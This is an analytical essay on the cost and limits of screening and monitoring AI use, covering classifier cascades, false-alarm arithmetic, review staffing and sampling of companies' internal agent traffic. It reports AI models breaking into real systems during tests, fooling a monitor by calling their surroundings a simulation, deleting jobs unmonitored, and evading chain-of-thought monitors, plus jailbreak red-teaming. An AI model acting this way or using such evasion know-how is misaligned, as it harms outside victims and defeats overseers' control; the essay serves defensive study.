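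This can change how risk grows with the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success and a 1% chance of detection, and the first detection stops every copy immediately. The chance that a success comes before the first detection is then about one in 10,000, by the formula used for attackers who learn. It would be the same if the attacker planned a billion attempts, because the defender would usually stop the copies after about a hundred. Without interruption, the risk from a million attempts would be 63%, as before.

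However, the defender has to respond quickly. If the copies make another 100,000 attempts while the defender is working out what has happened, the total risk is back up to about 9.5%. Thousands of copies working at once could make that many attempts quickly, and AISI's alarm came three days after the first unsanctioned actions. The risk then depends on the number of attempts made before the defender responds, which can still grow with the number of copies.

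The calculation also assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. If each misbehaving copy had its own 10% chance of detection, a defender would catch at least one of ten copies 65% of the time, and at least one of a hundred almost always. But a monitor with a blind spot for one copy probably has the same blind spot for the others. In its own tests, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would likely have missed Mythos 5's attack, because the model's written reasoning called the surroundings a simulation and the monitor accepted that claim. The monitor might also miss a hundred copies that made the same claim.

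Someone also has to check the records to find a tendency that copies share. Anthropic's first review found incidents dating back as far as April 2026, but the company ran it only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into a real company during a test. The review covered 141,006 runs and identified six that had reached real systems, four of them the Opus 4.7 runs. Anthropic later found a seventh, from January, that it had missed the first time, and went on to search 481 million transcripts.

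Once a developer knows about a bad tendency, it can retrain the model, which is a fixed-cost defense because one change reaches every copy that runs from the new weights. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking tasks and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of its runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, two newer models. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior and the models that misbehaved may have realized that the setting was fake. If the rates are taken at face value, the improvement would offset about two and a half times as many runs.

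A single training decision can also make every copy worse. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and one without. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable. The company now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misbehavior.

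If retraining takes too long, a developer can withdraw the model. Kumari reports that in June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds. Withdrawal stops honest users along with attackers, so a developer will hesitate to do it over a weak suspicion. It also works only while the developer controls the weights, because nobody can recall copies that strangers have already downloaded.

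Failed attempts from outside help defenders too. Abdelnabi and colleagues, who organized the email contest, used what they had learned from the 370,724 submissions in its first phase to strengthen their defenses, then held a second phase. None of the 90,916 new submissions beat the full set of defenses around GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models in the contest. The organizers changed several defenses at once, so they can't say which change mattered most.

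### How many events reveal an attacker

Often only a pattern across many events can show that an attack is under way. Suppose 1% of a normal user's requests look suspicious, compared with 3% of an attacker's. One suspicious request is weak evidence of an attack, but 30 in a thousand would be hard to explain by chance, since a normal user would average 10.

Let r₀ be the normal rate and r₁ the attacker's rate. A simple estimate of the number of events needed to tell them apart is

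n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × r₀(1 − r₀)/(r₁ − r₀)².

The two z values come from the bell curve and depend on the error rates the defender accepts. Wrongly flagging 5% of normal users gives z₁ = 1.645, and catching 90% of attackers gives z₂ = 1.282. The estimate is then 2.927² × 0.0099/0.0004, or about 210 events.

That is too optimistic, because the formula gives the attacker's count no more random variation than a normal user's. When each rate has its own variation, the formula becomes

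n ≈ [z₁√(r₀(1 − r₀)) + z₂√(r₁(1 − r₁))]²/(r₁ − r₀)²,

which gives about 365 events. With only 210, a defender who wanted to keep false alarms below 5% would have to wait for six suspicious events, and would catch about 60% of attackers rather than 90%. In laboratory contests between adaptive malware and a detector, Luo (2026), in *Whetstones*, put the price of evasion at about 240 events, though for a different kind of pattern.

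The closer the attacker stays to normal behavior, the longer the test takes:

| Attacker's rate of suspicious events | Events needed | Suspicious events by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 | 4 |
| 5% | 120 | 6 |
| 3% | 365 | 11 |
| 2% | 1,180 | 24 |

An attacker who blends in has to work more slowly, but gets more suspicious actions done before the defender can be confident. All these figures also assume that events are independent, so a harmless program that repeats one odd-looking request a hundred times would set off the alarm, even though the hundred requests are one piece of evidence.

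A false alarm rate of 5% is too high for a large service because it would flag 50,000 of every million honest users. Cutting the rate to one in a million takes only about four times as many events. This kind of test can therefore work for a very large number of honest users, as long as each attacker produces enough activity to judge.

An attacker who needs few events usually escapes detection. With the original rates of 1% and 3%, and false alarms below 5%, a defender would catch only about 19% of attackers who finish within 50 events. Eight copies that each produce 50 events would together supply enough evidence, but only if the defender can tell that the copies belong to the same attacker.

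## What does it cost to screen every attempt?

To find patterns in users' behavior, a defender first has to examine their requests, nearly all of which are harmless. Screening is a per-attempt defense, and companies that sell access to AI models keep its cost down by screening in stages.

### One request's path through the screen

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about growing bacteria. As the model writes its answer, an automated check that takes little compute scores the exchange for signs that it would help someone make a biological weapon. Usually the score is low and the user gets the answer. If the score is high, a larger classifier (an AI model trained to tell permitted text from forbidden text) checks the same exchange. If that classifier also flags it, the service stops the answer or passes the question to a weaker model, and may add the exchange to a queue for human review.

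Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. Its computing cost per request is

C = c₁ + e × c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ is the cost of the second, and e is the share of requests that the first check escalates to the second. If the first check costs a third as much as the second and escalates 10% of requests, C is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 times c₂. The cascade then costs less than half as much as running the expensive check on everything. The first check makes up 77% of the bill because it runs on every request, so escalating fewer requests would save little, while a much cheaper first check would save a lot.

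The first check can flag freely. Anthropic points out in *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* that a flag at this stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so it doesn't frustrate harmless users. But the first check must not miss many attempts, because those never reach the second. If the first flags 95% of attempts and the second catches 95% of those, together they catch only about 90%.

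OpenAI similarly uses small classifiers to pick out conversations on subjects such as biology and self-harm, and a slower model then reasons about whether each one breaks the written rules. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some launches and would be hard to extend to all content.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

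Anthropic has published costs for two generations of a system that screens for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which one classifier checked the user's question and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. Both learned from examples that an AI model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. In an automated test with 10,000 attack prompts, the classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. For attacks like those in the test, that reduction offsets about a twentyfold rise in attempts.

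The classifiers in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance. An earlier prototype held up through more than 3,000 hours of testing, but the paper acknowledges that this prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost a lot to run.

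Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the screen in three steps. They first replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that examines the question and answer together. This made the screen harder to evade but raised its cost by 50%. They then put a smaller classifier in front that cost a third as much to run and escalated 10% of traffic, the same proportions as in the example above. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe.

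A linear probe reuses activations, the internal values that the main model already computes as it writes each token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Averaging over neighboring tokens keeps one odd word from triggering it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier, so c₁ is almost zero.

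In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of their scores to determine whether to refuse. The combination works better than either alone, apparently because the errors of a probe and a classifier are more independent than those of two classifiers. Yang found something similar when combining fixed rules with an AI judge.

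| System | Computing cost (first-generation design = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade with small classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system achieves a 40-fold saving in computing over the exchange classifier. The saving over the first-generation design is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that screening adds roughly 1% to the computing used by its Claude Opus 4 model.

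The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the first-generation design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham's team reimplemented it. Both intermediate systems also refused less than the final one. The 0.05% figure comes from December 2025, when the final system ran in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded what it would have refused.

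Outside testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in the final system, a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions. They didn't find one, but one method worked on more than five of the questions. This is weak evidence that the final system is more secure than the first, because at the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. Experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the intermediate cascade, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

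It took 198,000 attempts to find one weakness. That doesn't make p one in 198,000, because an attacker who has found a working method can use it again.

### False alarms and the people who check them

With computing this cheap, false alarms become the tighter limit, because real attempts are so rare. The share of alarms that are real is

b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f],

where b is the share of events that are real attempts, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. When b is tiny, reducing f helps much more than raising d. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to the network where two-thirds of a perfect detector's alarms were real. If the detector caught only 70% of intrusions, the share would still be 58%.

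At a large AI service, real attempts could make up a much smaller share of alerts. Suppose the service handles a billion requests a day and flags 0.05% of them, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, which produces 500,000 alerts a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 5,200 people working eight hours a day, or about 7,300 employees if each has two days off a week. If only 100 of the billion requests are real attempts and the screen catches 90 of them, about one alert in 5,600 is real, and a reviewer would see a real one about every 58 working days.

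In this illustration, 99.98% of warnings are false, so such a reviewer would probably stop expecting to find anything. Axelsson cites studies in power stations, paper mills and similar plants that seem to show most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

The next table changes one part of the illustration at a time.

| Change | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Share that are real | Reviewers on duty |
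|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 90 | 1 in 5,600 | 5,200 |
| Screen catches every attempt | 500,000 | 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 5,200 |
| 100 times as many attempts | 509,000 | 9,000 | 1 in 57 | 5,300 |
| 10 times as much traffic and as many attempts | 5 million | 900 | 1 in 5,600 | 52,000 |
| A tenth as many false alarms | 50,000 | 90 | 1 in 560 | 520 |

A hundredfold rise in attempts barely changes the number of reviewers needed, because harmless traffic generates nearly all the alerts. But the screen still misses 10% of attempts, so 1,000 now get through each day instead of 10. Getting back to 10 would require a detection rate of 99.9% instead of 90%, and the simplest way to raise it is to flag more traffic.

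A company doesn't have to review every alert, since the screen has already blocked the answer. It does need people to decide whether to ban the account, call the police or correct the classifier. But if no one follows up, an attacker can keep trying and learn from each refusal.

A defender can also wait for further alarms before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes such rules, because responding to every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Suppose one user in ten million is an attacker, and each request has a 90% chance of setting off the screen if it comes from an attacker and a 0.05% chance if it comes from anyone else. After one alarm, the chance that the user is an attacker is about one in 5,600. It rises to 24% if the user's next request also sets off the screen, and to 99.8% after a third alarm in a row.

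These figures assume that a harmless user's alarms are independent, but often they won't be. For example, a virologist's work may set off the screen many times in one morning. Attackers can also spread their requests over many accounts, so that no single account triggers several alarms.

### Buying security with false alarms

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it accepted many more false alarms because the model was unusually good at hacking and biology. It set the classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless, leaving what it calls a safety margin. A reporter for Understanding AI set them off by asking "What is protein?" (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier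 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests and the safeguards covered more subjects.

The company reduced the harm from each false alarm by sending flagged questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. A slightly worse answer hurts users less than a refusal, so a service that does this can tolerate more false alarms.

Blocking a new attack can cause more false alarms. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

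Retraining can also reduce false alarms. In August, Anthropic rewrote its classifier's rules and retrained it on new data, which cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also reports that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests. Anthropic pays for retraining once, and the improvement then applies to every request.

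But retraining can't remove all the false alarms, because a researcher and an attacker could ask the same question, and no classifier could tell them apart from the text alone. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the germ it protects against, and the drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. In August, Fable 5 was still passing questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic plans to give approved researchers separate access, which would use information about who is asking.

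### Could AI do the reviewing?

People still judge many of the difficult cases. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review flagged accounts and conversations in context, because automated systems may detect a worrying signal without fully capturing the user's intent. They dismiss some cases and act on others, and a limited subset goes on to a deeper investigation. Privacy rules can also limit how many people may review conversations. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, only a small set of approved reviewers may read business customers' retained conversations, for instance after an automated flag.

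AI reviewers would be much cheaper than human reviewers and could start work as soon as traffic rose. If a human reviewer costs $30 an hour, a five-minute review costs $2.50. An AI reviewer that reads 20,000 tokens of a user's history and writes 2,000 tokens of analysis would cost 30 cents at Fable 5's launch prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. Reviewing 500,000 alerts a day would therefore cost $150,000 a day with AI reviewers, compared with $1.25 million with human reviewers.

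The AI reviewer could also serve as a third stage, so that people review only the alerts it doesn't dismiss. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real attempts, about 5,100 alerts a day would remain. One in 60 would be real, and 53 people could review them all. This estimate is probably optimistic, since the harmless requests that have already set off two checks are the ones that look most like attempts.

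OpenAI already uses a reasoning model for part of this work. It trained the model by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments, and staff can change the model's written rules faster than they could retrain an ordinary classifier. However, OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform open models that reason directly from the rules.

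The main risk is that AI reviewers share blind spots with the classifiers that send them cases, just as Yang's AI judges shared blind spots with each other. Attackers can also mislead an AI reviewer with the text they submit, much as Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled Anthropic's monitor.

Having people recheck a random sample of the AI reviewer's dismissals would reveal few of its mistakes. In the example above, only four or five of about 495,000 dismissals a day are real attempts. A team that rechecked 1,000 random dismissals a day, roughly ten people's work, would find a real attempt about once every 110 days. Planting known attacks among the alerts would measure the miss rate much faster, but only for attacks that the testers had thought of.

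Some companies are moving toward automated review, partly because business customers don't want outsiders reading their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previews a system for finding misuse across related interactions without showing the content to staff. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* warns customers that detection may be less accurate without human review.

### Who pays?

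At current prices, paying users' fees easily cover the computing cost of screening. A request with 1,000 tokens read and 1,000 written costs the user 6 cents at Fable 5's prices. OpenRouter's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists a small safety reviewer at 7.5 cents per million tokens read and 30 cents per million written. If the reviewer reads the exchange plus 1,000 tokens of rules and writes a 200-token verdict, each check costs about 0.03 cents. Checking every request would take about 0.5% of the user's payment, and checking only the 5.5% of requests that a nearly free probe escalates would take less than 0.03%. The company has to cover screening for free users from other income.

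Human review would cost $1.25 million a day, about 2% of the $60 million that a billion such requests bring in. The company could afford that today, but AI prices are falling and wages are not. If the price of a request fell to a tenth of what it is now, the same reviewers would cost about 21% of the income. If traffic grew tenfold, the company would also have to find and train ten times as many reviewers.

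Customers can also provide the reviewers. Under the arrangement in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems look for misuse and send what they find directly to the customer's staff. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, though customers who keep the data in their own cloud accounts pay for the storage. Each new customer adds reviewers as well as traffic, and those reviewers know the business. This should help against stolen passwords and misbehaving AI agents, but it wouldn't help if the customer's management were behind the attack.

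Screening also burdens harmless users with refusals and weaker answers, and it affects some users more than others. Even a rate of 0.05% could mean frequent interruptions for a toxicologist and none for an accountant. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

An attacker pays 6 cents for a single request, and the defender pays 0.03 cents to check it. But the defender also has to check all the harmless requests. With 100 real attempts among a billion requests, checking everything costs $285,000 a day, or $2,850 per attempt, which is almost 50,000 times what the attacker pays. The cascade reduces the cost per attempt to about $160. If attempts rose a hundredfold while harmless traffic stayed level, that cost would fall to less than $2, because the same screening would cover more attempts.

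An attacker's cost for each success includes all the failed attempts before it. At 6 cents each, the 198,000 attempts in Anthropic's test would cost about $12,000, while 1,736 hours of skilled work at $50 an hour would cost about $87,000. Most of the expense is therefore labor, which AI could reduce by searching for weaknesses automatically. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

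Attackers can avoid the screen by running a downloaded model on their own computers. They then pay only for computing.

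## Can monitoring keep up with an AI company's own agents?

An AI company has far more control over the models it runs than over a copy on someone else's computer. Its agents write code, run experiments and help train new models, and the company can record everything they do. But these agents often have access that no customer gets. If training has given a model a harmful tendency, thousands of instances could act on it inside the company's own systems without any outside attacker.

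### Stretching a few human audits

AI companies don't have enough staff to read everything their agents do, so they have a second AI model read the records and pick out the suspicious ones. The second model should be a trusted monitor, meaning one the company relies on because it seems unlikely to conspire with the agent. Companies often choose an older or weaker model because they have had longer to study it and it is less capable of elaborate deception. But a weaker model may not understand what a stronger one is doing. A copy of the agent would understand more, though it might share the agent's faults.

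In a simple version of this arrangement, the monitor gives every action a suspicion score, and people review the actions with the highest scores. Suppose their audit budget, the number of actions they have time to review, is 100 a day. Suppose also that the scores of harmless actions follow a bell curve, and that harmful actions score three standard deviations higher on average. The table shows what happens as the number of actions grows and the audit budget stays the same.

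| Actions a day | Share that people audit | Harmful actions caught if people audit at random | Harmful actions caught if the monitor chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 46% |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 0.01% | 24% |
| 10 million | 0.001% | 0.001% | 10% |

Using the monitor to choose which actions to audit makes each audit much more useful. If the number of actions rises tenfold and the number of auditors stays the same, random audits catch a tenth of the share of harmful actions they caught before, while audits chosen by the monitor catch about half the share they did. The auditors still fall behind. If one action in a million is harmful, they miss about nine harmful actions a day at 10 million actions a day, compared with less than one at a million.

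Auditing a fixed share of actions avoids this decline. If people always review the top 1%, they keep catching 75% of harmful actions, however many instances are running. But at 10 million actions a day, they would have to do 100,000 reviews a day, which would require about 1,040 people if each review takes five minutes. The number of harmful actions they miss also still rises in proportion to the total number of actions.

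Anthropic ran into a similar limit when checking its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practices. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge each one that the automated review flagged. In April it stopped all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. It also found that some reviewers had dismissed real problems as false alarms.

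### What Anthropic samples

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes how the company monitors its internal use of AI. Most of this monitoring is offline, meaning that it reviews an agent's actions afterward. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, summarizes the sampling rates. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, act as monitors. Opus 4.6 reads only what the agent wrote, while Opus 4.8 also reads the request.

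| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share that the monitor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | Opus 4.6 | 100% |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Opus 4.8 | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Opus 4.8 | 0.02%, applied inconsistently |

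A second stage removes false alarms and sends researchers about 50 trajectories a week, each the full record of one agent's run. If each takes an hour to read, this is little more than one person's job. Reviewing ten times as many would take 12 or 13 people, which Anthropic could afford if it could find enough people with the right skills. The current amount of human review therefore looks more like a choice than a hard limit.

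It makes sense to read more of the traffic that could do more damage, and the table mostly follows that principle, but it is hard to know in advance which traffic that is. In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", mainly because of the hacking incidents that summer. According to ai.rud.is, all the incidents behind that change happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

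### What a small sample can catch

Suppose a monitor reads a share s of the traffic and flags a share d of the misbehavior it reads. It then catches any one harmful act with probability s × d, and it catches at least one of k independent acts with probability

1 − (1 − s × d)^k.

If s is 0.2% and d is 80%, s × d is 0.16%, or one in 625. A behavior must then occur about 430 times for the monitor to have an even chance of catching it at least once. The 80% is an assumption, which the next table also uses for each of Anthropic's sampling rates.

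| Share that the monitor reads | Chance of catching a single act | Occurrences for an even chance of one catch | Occurrences for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1 | 2 |
| 25% | 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 5% | 4% | 17 | 74 |
| 0.2% | 0.16% | 433 | 1,871 |
| 0.02% | 0.016% | 4,332 | 18,722 |

Monitoring a small sample of runs is a reasonable way to find common misbehavior. If a model did something wrong in one run out of 10,000, ten million runs would contain about 1,000 cases, and a 0.2% sample would probably include one that the monitor flagged. The company could then look for the rest and retrain the model. With more instances, it would find the problem sooner, because cases accumulate faster. On average, though, the behavior occurs 625 times by the time the monitor first flags it, and any delay in responding adds more cases when more instances are running.

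The sample is almost useless against a single decisive act, such as stealing a model's weights. The monitor would miss such an act 99.84% of the time, and would otherwise detect it only after it had happened.

A monitor's chance of catching a harmful run depends heavily on whether it samples whole runs or individual steps. In seven test runs, Anthropic's models broke into real systems. A monitor that sampled 0.2% of whole runs and flagged 80% of the bad ones it sampled would have had about a 1% chance of flagging any of the seven. If it had sampled individual steps at the same rates, it would have had a 55% chance of flagging a single run with 500 visibly harmful steps. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so they may well have contained that many. But the 55% figure assumes that the monitor's errors are independent from step to step, and an agent that gives the same misleading explanation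 at every step could cause the same error each time.

### Searching the records afterwards

A company that keeps its records can go back and read more of them, as Anthropic did twice in the summer of 2026. Its July scan of about 141,000 hacking-test transcripts found three incidents. To finish quickly, the company had AI agents search for the relevant records, but they overlooked a set of tests that had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

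By then, the office of Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, had demanded information about the incidents. Its follow-up letter asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three it had disclosed were the only ones, but the first scan had missed others.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), these included all the records of the company's hacking and security research team, many tests unrelated to hacking, training environments, and logs of agents that other agents had started. The first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude. In the second stage, Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

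AI made a search of this size possible. People spending five minutes on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would have needed more than 400 years of full-time work to read them. An AI review would cost about $2.8 million at 30 cents per transcript, the price assumed earlier for reviewing a user's history. Reviewing all 481 million would cost about $144 million. These are only rough estimates, because long agent runs cost more than 30 cents to read and Anthropic doesn't pay its own list prices.

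The result is reassuring only about incidents that involve internet access. The search started from signs of such access, so it wasn't designed to find harm that needs no connection, such as an agent quietly spoiling an experiment. Finding all four known incidents is also weak evidence that the search missed little. A search that caught each such incident only 47% of the time would still find all four about one time in 20, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

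The review also came late. Anthropic discovered the January incident about seven months after it happened. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public collection of programs, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Review after the fact can't undo a break-in, though it can help a developer correct a model and warn victims.

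The same method helped with an older gap in Anthropic's screening of people. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, the classifiers that block dangerous biology did not screen traffic from about 50,000 contractors who rate the company's models. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic still had transcripts, so a newer model could review them. Apart from deliberate tests, the model flagged 62, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

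A company can't search for misbehavior in activity it didn't log. In another case that ai.rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, which also ran unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't check. When no activity is monitored, monitoring is no more likely to catch a behavior that happens often than one that happens once, and the company finds out only if the damage is visible.

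### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic tested several defenses on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Most of them act before the harm happens.

| Defense | When it acts | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| New live monitors | Before the action | Catch such behavior reliably |
| Hacking classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Before the action | Would have blocked all three |
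| Classifiers for autonomous work in products such as Claude Code | Before the action | Would have blocked two |
| New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning | Afterwards | Would have missed Mythos 5 and caught the others |

None of these defenses was running during the incidents. Anthropic had deliberately left the hacking classifiers off, as is usual when testers want to measure what a model can do. The results show that suitable defenses existed or could be built, but they are weaker evidence of how well those defenses would handle the next incident. Three cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, and Anthropic developed the new live monitors after it knew what had gone wrong.

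The offline monitor missed only one incident, the one that concerned Anthropic most, in which it accepted Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first made a similar mistake. In July it said publicly that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, after replaying the runs with altered evidence, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude had written about itself.

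A live monitor can block a rare, decisive act before it happens. If it checks every action and catches 80% of harmful ones, it would cut successes to a fifth, enough to offset a fivefold rise in attempts. But checking each action before it runs takes time, and every false alarm interrupts real work. Offline monitoring is less disruptive because a false alarm takes up only a reviewer's time.

### What outsiders can check

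A sampling rate and a detection rate are not enough to judge a monitoring system. A harmful act is caught only if the monitor reads it and flags it, the second stage doesn't discard the flag, and a human reviewer recognizes the problem. The overall chance of catching it is the product of these four rates. If the monitor reads everything and flags 80% of harmful acts, and each of the last two steps succeeds 90% of the time, that chance is about 65%. If the monitor reads only 0.2% of activity, it is about one in 770.

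Companies estimate some of these rates with synthetic attacks, invented records of an AI doing something harmful. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic published how often its monitors flagged such records, but not how many passed the later filters and reached a person. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this reveals little about subtler cases if the employees noticed only obvious ones.

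To judge whether monitoring keeps up, an outsider would need to know what share of each kind of traffic a company monitors, how many synthetic attacks reach a reviewer, and how many of those the reviewer escalates. The time between an attack and its detection matters too, since even a monitor that catches every attack can't prevent much if it takes three months. All of these figures depend on how closely the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. Anthropic's August report supplied the sampling rates, including some unflattering ones, which is an improvement.

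METR had unusual access to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. It examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it hold up well against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected this to become substantially easier within months.

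Any bias in that assessment probably favored the companies. Each company could leave the project without public notice and could redact or anonymize confidential information about itself. METR also acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to its conclusions.

In METR's more direct test of one company's monitoring, a researcher working inside Anthropic defeated existing monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). METR judged that current models would find this very hard because monitors could also see their planning. That judgment depends on models continuing to plan where monitors can see it.

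By October, METR's view of Anthropic was more critical. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because the safeguards or training were good. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and examples missing from the report's public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the report's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing.

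If the models' limited ability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models improve, even if the number of instances stays the same. This part of METR's assessment is therefore the least reassuring about the future.

Anthropic has since agreed to give METR access similar to an employee's, but outside auditors also have a fixed budget. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes the step but says that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Krell suggests that the number of researchers should grow with the models' abilities. It would also make sense for the number to grow with the amount of work agents do, unless the researchers can automate much of their own work.

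### When reasoning becomes harder to read

Many monitors rely on a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. A plan is often easier to recognize there than in a long list of commands. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AISI reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that this evidence was becoming less dependable. They tracked the properties that make it possible to catch a model misbehaving and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

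*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, describes the main tests. Recent models could solve much harder mathematics problems than earlier ones without writing down their working. They were also better at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when asked to, though they struggled to do this over very long texts. In simulations, recent models told to leave a restricted environment more often succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions.

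The last result is the most worrying for a company that monitors its own agents, but the test favored the models in some ways. The clearest difference was in the weakest environment, with the developer's safeguards turned off. The model with the highest success rate refused to try in most of its runs, and the monitor still caught nearly all cases requiring the most complicated actions. The experiments measured what models can do when instructed and did not test how often they would do it without instructions.

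According to the same article, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also found their newest models harder to monitor than earlier ones. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

A drop in the detection rate matters most when coverage is high. Suppose the rate falls from 80% to 40%. With full coverage, the share of harmful acts that the monitor misses triples, from 20% to 60%. With 0.2% coverage, that share rises only from 99.84% to 99.92%. Anthropic can fix thin coverage by paying for more computing. Once the monitor reads everything, the detection rate limits how many harmful acts it catches, and no one yet knows how to keep that rate from falling as models improve.

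### What changed after August

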